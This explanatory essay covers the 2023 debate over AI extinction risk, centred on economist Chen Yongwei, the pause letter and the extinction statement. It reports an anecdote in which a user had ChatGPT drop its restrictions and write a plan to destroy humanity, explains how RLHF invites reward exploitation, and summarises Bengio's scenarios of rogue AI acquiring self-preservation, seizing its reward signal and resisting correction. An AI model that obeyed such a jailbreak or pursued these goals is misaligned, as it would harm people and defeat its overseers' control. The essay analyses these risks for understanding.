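# Chen Yongwei on the Western debate over AI and human extinction

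## Who is Chen Yongwei, and which debates was he explaining?

Chen Yongwei (陈永伟) is a Chinese economist and columnist. He reportedly heads research at *Comparative Studies* (《比较》), a Chinese economics journal, and writes for the *Economic Observer* (经济观察报), a business weekly. One of the subjects he is said to have taken up for Chinese readers is the 2023 Western debate over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity and whether the companies building it should stop. Two public documents shaped that debate. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a one-sentence statement in May addressed extinction. The debate also divided three computer scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their field, for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had become alarmed, while Yann LeCun, then chief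 AI scientist at Meta, thought the alarm was misplaced.

A search found neither Chen's newspaper columns on the argument nor an account of his training, so the columns' titles, dates and occasions remain unknown. An academic paper from the same year, *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"; Chen, 2023), gives some idea of how he approached AI. It surveys the opportunities and risks of generative AI and appeared in Shandong University's journal of philosophy and social sciences. The name is common, so the paper could be by someone else; it is attributed to the columnist here because of its subject and the economics in it.

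It contains a lot of economics. Chen attributes the boom in generative AI to progress in algorithms, computing power and data, and thinks the algorithms mattered most. For consumers, he looks at how the technology affects their free time and the quantity, quality and variety of the goods they buy. For industry, he expects faster automation, more invention through new combinations of existing ideas, and new inputs to production, especially data. He thinks ChatGPT may mark the turn from specialised AI to general-purpose AI.

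His abstract then lists the problems: unemployment, inequality, monopoly, intellectual property, security and privacy, ethics, and energy use. The remedies are industrial policy, employment and welfare policy, and legislation, all tools that a government already has. The list does not include extinction, which shows that an economist's attention went first to other problems. The omission may not mean much more than that, because an abstract is short and a paper in the journal's third issue of 2023 may well have gone to the editors before the open letter came out.

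### Three terms

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This would include a future in which people live comfortably but can never again decide anything important, but not a war that killed hundreds of millions and left the survivors able to rebuild. Much of the public argument in 2023 used "extinction" and "existential risk" interchangeably, although extinction is only one of the outcomes that "existential risk" covers.

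Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The term refers only to ability and does not imply consciousness or a wish to dominate. Superintelligence was still at the centre of the dispute in October 2025, when more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing it. The Decoder reported that they wanted the ban to hold until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it.

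Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because developers do not write out a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it until its output scores well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. If they reward answers that human raters like, they may get a system that flatters the raters. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is that nobody could correct a superintelligent one afterwards. Bengio calls the bad case "rogue AI". In *Will AI kill everyone?*, jai quotes him as defining it as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

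### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, but the letter reached the public a week later. *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a study of Chinese reactions by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, dates the letter 29 March. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, on 14 March.

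The signers asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, with independent experts auditing compliance. Other AI research could continue. The letter also asked governments for further measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

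The main reason the signers gave was the race between companies. In a passage that Murray (2023) quotes, the letter said the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that no one, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away even satisfying jobs, and build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us. The letter thus raised extinction alongside worries about misinformation and work that an economist like Chen would recognise from his own list. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signers replied that this point had come.

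The request had a technical flaw, because no one can measure before training starts whether a system will be "more powerful than GPT-4." The obvious proxy is the amount of computation used in training, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so an outside inspector would not have known what the limit was.

Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signers in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the total later passed 30,000. Bengio, one of the signers, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he wanted to alert the public because companies were speeding up at the expense of precaution and ethics. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but the unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. The letter also had Chinese signers, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese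 Academy of Sciences, who told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that a six-month pause was necessary but not long enough.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but this was OpenAI's own schedule and he did not present it as compliance. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk, the letter's most famous signer, announced his own AI company. The letter failed as a demand, but it did much better at getting the public's attention, which was the aim Bengio gave for signing it.

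### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second document on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was short on purpose. According to its introduction, people in the field found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement was meant to help them do so. It was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Strictly speaking, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that the others know it. A researcher who is privately worried but assumes that colleagues would laugh will keep quiet. A public list of several hundred names removes that reason for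 silence.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers on the first day, including top executives of three leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported that three Chinese scientists also signed: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who had now signed both documents.

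The signatories agreed on less than the headlines suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, and within days was explaining that he did not believe AI could drive humanity extinct. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he took the sentence to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to take seriously, but not one to panic over. That reading is a bit strained, since the sentence uses the word "extinction", but he has some room for it because the sentence ranks priorities without giving a probability. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. The press release's headline blurred this by describing the *risk* of extinction as on the scale of nuclear war, which is a claim about size that the sentence itself does not make.

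The two documents therefore committed their signers to different things. The pause letter named an addressee, an action and a length of time, even if its threshold was hard to define. Anyone running a laboratory would have had to stop work while hoping that competitors did the same. The extinction statement named no one and required nothing in particular, so Altman could sign it in May and go on building models in June without contradicting himself. Goudarzi (2023), reporting on the statement for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it "yet another warning". Its demands were much weaker than the letter's, but it was blunter about the danger, since it dropped the letter's concerns about propaganda and jobs and kept only extinction.

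Someone can therefore accept the warning and reject the halt, as Hinton did. He left Google at the start of May, partly because of his age. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he also left because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, explaining in a CNN interview that month that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. Bengio signed both documents and LeCun signed neither. When a rumor spread in March that LeCun had signed the pause letter, he publicly denied it and said he disagreed with its premise.

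## How did he judge the arguments that AI could end humanity?

Chen wrote *Beyond ChatGPT* too early to judge either document or the quarrel between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The paper lists 27 February 2023 as the access date for the web pages it cites, about a month before the pause letter came out. The author's note identifies him as head of the research department at *Comparative Studies*, which confirms who wrote the paper. The paper does record his view of what these systems could do just before the argument broke out, and it contains a single sentence about the destruction of humanity. His economics is also relevant to a pause, though he didn't write it for that purpose.

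### The chatbot's plan

The sentence appears in Chen's discussion of ethics, where he makes two complaints about generative AI. The first is discrimination. In a test he cites, ChatGPT answered that only white men become scientists. The second is improper speech. Companies block certain topics, he writes, but users can persuade a model to discuss them. In his example, a user told ChatGPT to drop all its restrictions and supply a plan for destroying humanity, and it did. Chen took the story from a company's news page and didn't discuss it further before turning to electricity in the next paragraph.

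It was reasonable to treat the plan for destroying humanity as speech, because the ChatGPT of February 2023 produced text in a browser window, and many novels contain such plans. Someone can think AI is dangerous without claiming that this plan was. But the story shows how weak the company's control over its product was. Chen had described that control a few pages earlier but didn't connect it to the story.

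OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make ChatGPT behave. People score a sample of the model's answers. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores, and then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Chen says the result is a system that fits human preferences and values. He calls the last step adversarial training between the two models, which is a small but important error. Adversarial training would improve the reward model along with the language model, but OpenAI's method normally keeps the reward model fixed, so the language model can learn to exploit any flaw in its scoring. This is a small-scale version of the alignment problem. Chen presents the method as the cure for improper output but then gives an example of it failing.

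### What the three scientists claimed

Hinton first became alarmed when he compared how people and digital models share knowledge. People must put what they have learned into sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each. But a company can run thousands of copies of one model, let each learn from different data, and then average the changes to their internal settings, so that every copy has what any of them learned. With a trillion settings, one such exchange moves at least ten billion times as much information as a sentence. Hinton also noticed that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person, though he guessed it had a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he thought its way of learning might be better than ours.

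This does not yet show that AI could cause extinction, since a library also holds more than any person knows. The next step in the argument is that a system able to set its own subgoals would find that more control helps with almost any goal. It might be good at getting that control, having read everything people have written about manipulating each other. Hinton did not claim to have shown that this would happen. In May 2023 he said "it's not clear to me that we can solve this problem."

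Bengio set out his reasoning more formally that month in a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He argued that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match them. A machine that learned as well as a person would soon do better, because computers have more memory and exchange information faster. If people gave such a system goals that did not strictly include human well-being and let it act, it could do catastrophic harm. This might happen because someone built a rogue system on purpose, or because a system with a harmless goal acquired self-preservation as a subgoal. A system might also seize control of its own reward signal and then have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. Companies or armies might give AI systems more and more autonomy because the cautious ones lose to their rivals. One such system could be enough, even if most developers were careful.

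Bengio had given a more immediate worry when he signed the pause letter. He wrote that the newest systems could trick people into believing they were talking with a peer, and he wanted time to develop national and international rules.

LeCun rejected the argument because he thought that language models were fundamentally limited, and that whoever built something better would also know how to control it. Spyscape's *Do We Need A Break?* quotes him calling the fears "insanely overstated". He found it very improbable that people could be clever enough to build superintelligent systems and yet "not smart enough to design good objectives so they behave properly". He has also long held that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, since evolution gave that wish to social animals like us and nobody has to build it into a machine.

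The remark about dominance does not answer Hinton and Bengio, whose argument only requires that control be useful to a system. The remark about objectives does not address the alignment problem, and Chen's anecdote is a small counterexample, since OpenAI was able to build ChatGPT but not to stop it from writing the plan. LeCun's best answer is that engineers fix such faults by trial and error, as they did with aircraft engines, and that he would build objectives into future systems instead of training them to please raters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would still be able to prevent a second serious failure after the first.

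### Where Chen's premises lead

Chen had already accepted some of the premises that Hinton's and Bengio's arguments rely on. He thought ChatGPT might mark a turn to general-purpose AI, which his English abstract calls "AGI", artificial general intelligence. In his account, older "analytical" AI made predictions and could at most assist people, while generative systems can make their own judgements.

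In his pages on employment he also documents the collapse of an older belief about what machines could not do. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely machines were to replace the workers in 702 American occupations. They assumed that creativity, social intelligence and delicate handling would stay difficult for machines. Chen sets their estimates beside a 2023 list from *Business Insider* of the ten jobs most exposed to ChatGPT. Frey and Osborne had given primary-school teachers a 0.44 per cent chance of replacement, media workers 1.5 per cent and legal workers 3.5 per cent, and teaching, media and law were all on the new list. (He misreports their best-known result. The 47 per cent that they put at high risk was a share of American jobs, not of occupations.)

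Chen had seen a careful forecast about the limits of AI start to look wrong within ten years, but he drew a conclusion only about graduates' jobs. He could have concluded more broadly that experts' confidence about what AI cannot do deserves little weight, which would have counted against LeCun's view of language models.

Elsewhere Chen describes the systems as more limited. He writes that they recombine their training material without judging whether the output makes sense, and he cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who called ChatGPT high-tech plagiarism. But in his economic analysis, Chen expects this same kind of recombination to produce new inventions, so the limitation offers little reassurance that the systems couldn't outwit people. If recombination can produce new drugs and chip layouts, it can presumably also produce new weapons or a way around a safeguard. He does not discuss this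 tension. Judging by this paper, he was closer to Hinton than to LeCun about what the technology could become, but he had not asked whether anyone would be able to control it.

### The economics of a pause

Six months after the pause letter, Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He said many executives privately wanted a pause, but competition had trapped them, and "no company can pause alone". Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two laboratories each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a laboratory that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 rather than 3.

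Chen's section on monopoly is about market power, but it also bears on whether there is a way out. Some economists hold that a market with few firms still works well as long as the law lets others enter. Chen objects that cost is a barrier too. No law kept anyone out of generative AI, and the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, was public, but hardly anyone could afford the training. Having so few firms is bad for consumers but helps make a pause possible, because there are fewer firms to persuade and a giant computing centre is hard to hide. Firms that deal with each other year after year can also punish cheating. If one breach ends the deal for good, then with the numbers above, a laboratory does better to keep pausing as long as it values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's.

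A pause is harder to sustain when the reward for racing alone is large. If that reward is 40 instead of 4, because whoever reaches superintelligence first stays ahead, companies will keep to a pause only if they value next year's payoff at least about 95 per cent as much as this year's. Few companies are that patient. But if their executives also believe that the winner would lose control of the system, winning is worth nothing to them and the dilemma disappears. So whether a pause can hold depends partly on whether Hinton and Bengio have convinced those executives of the danger.

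Chen worried that AI would have too little competition, while the letter's signers thought it already had too much. An antitrust economist may see any agreement among rivals to stop developing a product as a cartel, which is one reason to prefer the government order that the signers wanted as a fallback. And if regulators tried to end the monopoly by helping new firms enter, more companies would join the race to develop AI. The best reply on Chen's behalf is that one unchallenged company with a superintelligent system would also be dangerous, even if the system did exactly what the company wanted.

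Chen points out that Microsoft worked with OpenAI without taking control of it, which helped Microsoft avoid the regulators and let it isolate itself from risk if necessary. His observation about incentives also applies to the safety debate, because a company that collects much of the gain and can shed much of the loss will accept more danger than the public would.

His approach to law is a worse fit for extinction. For most harms, Chen would first apply existing rules, learn from individual cases, and legislate only where that fails. This works for fraud or copyright, where courts see the same harm many times and can order compensation. Nobody could learn from a case of extinction, so an economist has to weigh the risk beforehand. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives. If a six-month pause removed a hundredth of that risk, it would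 save 80,000 lives on average, but it could also delay real benefits. Chen reports that a new drug takes about 12 years and $2.6 billion to develop, and that one company used generative AI to find a promising molecule in 21 days. Nobody knows whether a pause would remove a hundredth of the risk, half of it or none. The signers of the letter gave no estimate, and an economist could fairly have pressed them for one.

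By 2026, people inside the AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. People in a prisoner's dilemma should behave this way, since each wants a halt that also binds the others. These appeals also weaken a charge that critics made in 2023, that a pause mainly suited companies that had fallen behind. OpenAI had not fallen behind, although a leader has its own commercial reason to want a freeze, which would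 preserve its lead.

### How his forecasts turned out

Chen's predictions were about the economy. He expected generative AI to hit educated office workers hardest, citing a study that rated 95 of 126 professional occupations as fully exposed to ChatGPT and none of 51 elementary ones. He wisely said only that graduate unemployment might become a problem. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. Chen seems to have been right about who was exposed, but neither study found mass unemployment.

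His prediction about monopoly was less accurate. He thought the technology would very likely strengthen the existing giants, which would work with smaller inventors to avoid regulators. The cost barrier was real, but OpenAI, one of the smaller partners, became a giant itself. Chen put its value at $29 billion at the start of 2023, and investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best public reasoning system and let anyone download it for free. Each new competitor is another party that would have to agree to a pause, and no agreement could control a model that anyone can download.

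The boldest guess, that ChatGPT might mark the shift to general-purpose AI, has held up best. Axios described the summer of 2026 as one of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities".

### Where Hinton, Bengio and LeCun stand now

None of the three has changed sides. Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The design follows from his 2023 argument that the danger comes from giving a very capable system goals and letting it act. Its weakness is commercial. Customers want systems that do things, so a company that sells only careful answers may lose to one that sells agents.

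Hinton still gives much the same warning. He told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Dong (2025) notes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that the talk's title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", was the one Hinton had used almost exclusively since leaving Google. In May 2023 he said that a part of him regretted his life's work, but by 2025 he said he did not feel that guilty. He reckoned that without him things might have come a week or two later, according to TMTPost's conference interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He now also proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby manages to control its far more intelligent mother through her care for it. The analogy describes what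 a solution would look like, but evolution gave mothers those instincts, and nobody has shown how to instill them in AI by training.

Others have moved closer to his view. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's non-profit to reduce the danger.

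LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI around models of the physical world instead of language. The following May, Doocs' *The Great AI Debate* (2026) still listed him among those who think the field is on the wrong path. The year's advances have made his claim that language models were near their limit hard to defend, but they don't settle his other claim, that builders can give a system safe objectives. He and Hinton have moved closer on that question. When Hinton proposed building maternal instincts into AI in August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan to hardwire objectives and guardrails into a system's design. LeCun considers this ordinary engineering to be done once the systems exist, while Hinton wants the problem solved beforehand.

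## What did he think China should take from the debate?

Chen advised China to develop generative AI and regulate it at the same time, with most of the emphasis on development. His advice in *Beyond ChatGPT* predates the pause letter, and he worried most that China would fall behind.

Foreign teams, mostly at large companies, had invented almost all the main training methods and the Transformer. Anyone could use them for free, but Chen thought that a country building on designs it had not mastered could be "seized by the neck" (卡脖子), the usual Chinese phrase for dependence on a foreign supplier. Large models also need the most advanced chips, which China was bad at designing and making. As a warning, Chen cited the Soviet Union, which set out in the 1960s to copy the American semiconductor industry. He said the copying badly damaged the Soviets' own research and was part of the reason they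 stayed behind.

The worry makes more sense for chips than for algorithms, because a government can block chip shipments but nobody can recall a published paper. DeepSeek built its January 2025 model on a version of the Transformer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money.

Chen recommended a fairly liberal industrial policy. After ChatGPT's success, some local governments offered to support companies that would build a Chinese equivalent. He thought this was a mistake, because officials would be picking a winner while researchers were still inventing new methods, and companies might get stuck with an old one. He wanted the state to pay for things that every competitor needs, such as computing centres and research on chips and quantum computing. He also wanted a Chinese open-source platform, because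 a change in foreign policy could disrupt access to the existing ones. DeepSeek's success supports his view that officials shouldn't pick winners, since the company grew out of a hedge fund rather than a ministry's plan.

Chen also suggested an agency like DARPA, which funds advanced research for the American military. The new agency's project managers would borrow people from companies, institutes and government, then help pay to bring the results to market. He reasoned that rival companies would not cooperate by themselves and that much academic work never became a product. This proposal fits less well with his others, because somebody at the agency would have to choose the projects, which is also a way of picking winners.

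### Jobs, taxes and existing law

Chen wanted the state to help people who lost their jobs to AI. They could borrow money for retraining against their future wages, employers could promise to hire them, and the government would subsidise employers who did. For those who still found no work, he proposed a basic safety net funded by a tax on companies that develop AI or use it on a large scale. A company that hired people instead would pay less tax. If AI eventually created enough wealth, the same tax could fund a universal basic income.

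He wanted officials to try existing law first, which included binding rules on recommendation algorithms, online content and "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media). He saw no need to amend competition law. He thought copyright was more urgent, because companies needed to know when they could train a model on someone else's work without permission.

A year later his emphasis had shifted a little. In *理性看待AI的短期和长期影响* ("Rationally Assessing the Short-term and Long-term Impacts of AI"), Chen (2024) called AI a general-purpose technology, like earlier ones that had transformed whole economies. He thought it seemed to matter so little because it was still in its "sowing stage". Electric motors are the standard example of such a delay, since factories gained little from them until owners rearranged the machinery, which took decades. Chen wanted policy to hurry AI towards its "harvest stage",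 with plans for unemployment ready beforehand.

In 2023 he worried that China could not build the technology, and in 2024 that the economy was not ready to use it. The second worry also makes his tax harder to defend, because the tax would fall on the companies that adopted AI fastest. He could answer that people will resist a technology that leaves them poor, but then the size of the tax matters a lot, and *Beyond ChatGPT* gives no rate.

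### What he would have said about a pause

*Beyond ChatGPT* contains no advice on slowing down, alignment research or international rules. Chen wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" of the technology, but that doesn't show whether he would have opposed the pause letter. The letter called for a halt only above the level of GPT-4, and no Chinese company had a system that good. A pause would have stopped OpenAI while its Chinese competitors kept working up to the limit, so someone who mainly wanted China to catch up had a selfish reason to sign. But the letter also called for governments to track large stocks of computing power, and a country trying to build up its own may not want foreigners tracking it.

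His views on safety research are just as hard to guess. Chen proposed the DARPA-like agency to help China catch up, though it would also have suited safety research well, because no single company earns much from making everyone's systems safer. His wish to depend less on foreign technology doesn't show that he would have rejected a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements without sharing a supply chain.

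### The Chinese survey

Some of Chen's compatriots did answer the question directly. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a partner institute ran an anonymous online survey, which had 566 respondents across China by 4 April 2023, less than a week after the letter came out. They divided almost evenly:

| Position on the pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% |
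| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

The other 7 per cent or so are unexplained. A second question got a much clearer answer, with 90.81 per cent wanting an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Even among opponents of the pause, 82.66 per cent agreed. But the question did not say what the framework would contain or cost, which made it easy to support.

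The sample was also far from representative of China. About 92 per cent had already heard of giant AI models and 85 per cent had used them. People who worked on large models were among the least keen on a pause. The survey gives 45.71 per cent both as their share of all opponents and as the share of them who were opposed. Only the second fits the other percentages, and it works out at 32 people out of 70. Zeng Yi, the survey's first author, had signed the pause letter, though the results did little to support his side.

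Supporters of a pause said they feared opaque systems, loss of control, unemployment and even the enslavement of humanity. Opponents said the benefits were larger, that nobody would really stop, or that the models were overrated. Some wrote that "both development and governance are necessary", which is almost exactly Chen's formula. His optimism was also common, since 86 per cent expected large models to be good for society. He was unusual in how much he thought about competition between countries. The survey lists that concern among the supporters' reasons, but for only 0.15 per cent of participants, which is less than one person.

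He also seems to have wanted less new regulation than most of them, although someone could support a mandatory framework and build it from existing law.

### Zeng Yi's objection

Zeng did not mention Chen, but his reasons for signing are the best objection to Chen's advice. Chen advised relying on existing law because the technology moved so fast that new legislation would always lag behind. Zeng was also concerned with speed. He told Shen that generative models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all rushing into large models, he said, and few explained how they would prevent harm. He wanted people to stop and deal with some of the risks first. He thought the threat from AI was as important as climate change and possibly more urgent, and he said governance was no longer optional.

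Chen did not reply in *Beyond ChatGPT*, but his argument suggests a reply. Rules written before anyone has seen the harm may target the wrong thing, whereas officials can enforce existing rules now. This reply does not address systems that people can no longer switch off, which Zeng also had in mind. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that humanity had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding a solution might take decades. If it does take decades, a six-month pause could only be a beginning. In October 2025 The Decoder reported a call for a ban with no fixed length, which would avoid this problem, though the signers also warned that companies might build superintelligence within the coming decade.

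Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has led the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, has also gone further than Chen. With Bengio, Hinton and others, he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That would be a very large change of priorities for any country, and an expensive one for a country that thinks it is behind. But Xue's co-authorship shows that a senior Chinese policy adviser could take the extreme risks seriously without asking China to give up AI.

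### What China has done since

China has mostly done what Chen recommended, though there is no evidence that he influenced its decisions. Officials were already using similar language in January 2022, when a government document on internet platforms paired "development and regulation."

In July 2023 seven government agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. The rules gave development and security equal weight, and they required companies whose public services could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chen had advised relying on existing law, and the rules were a faster and more specific response. But they exempted organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could still train a model much stronger than GPT-4 and keep it in-house. The pause letter was meant to stop such training.

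Concern about larger dangers then grew. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of oversight to ensure AI safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. The policies that followed fit that description. In July 2025 the government published an action plan for global AI governance that called for timely risk assessment, and it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A month later, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The AI Plus plan is close to the push from sowing to harvest that Chen had asked for in 2024, but the governance plan goes beyond anything in his 2023 advice.

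*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of people in Chinese media, policy and science who think AI is overhyped and its deployment poorly coordinated. They also worry about workers and safety. Chen can answer the charge of hype with his theory of a sowing stage, in which the gains come late. But unless he says how long that stage should last, he can use the theory to excuse almost any disappointing result.

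China still had no general AI law in mid-2026, although it had decided to start drafting one. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive the law. It objects that early, strict and comprehensive regulation treats all AI as one thing and all its risks as if they would arrive together. Chen would probably agree. But the essay also traces many of the risks to a mismatch between 能 (roughly, capability) and 智 (roughly, wisdom), the two halves of the Chinese word for intelligence. Hinton and Bengio also fear a very capable system with poor judgement about what to do, so the diagnosis does not obviously support a relaxed approach.

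Progress on international rules has lagged behind the speeches about them. Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks one reason is that countries and companies promote whichever definition of AI risk suits their own interests. Chen's concern about foreign chips and algorithms fits that pattern, as does an American company's concern about Chinese competitors. Dong sees this competition between definitions as a necessary way to learn under uncertainty, which is reasonable as long as the mistakes are small enough to learn from.

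Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues for cooperation in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). A misaligned system could threaten both countries, so he wants them to assess risks jointly, coordinate against malicious users and expand academic exchange. Neither side would have to stop training models, so even a government that shared Chen's fear of falling behind could accept all of this. These measures are easier to agree on than a pause, but they would not slow the race.
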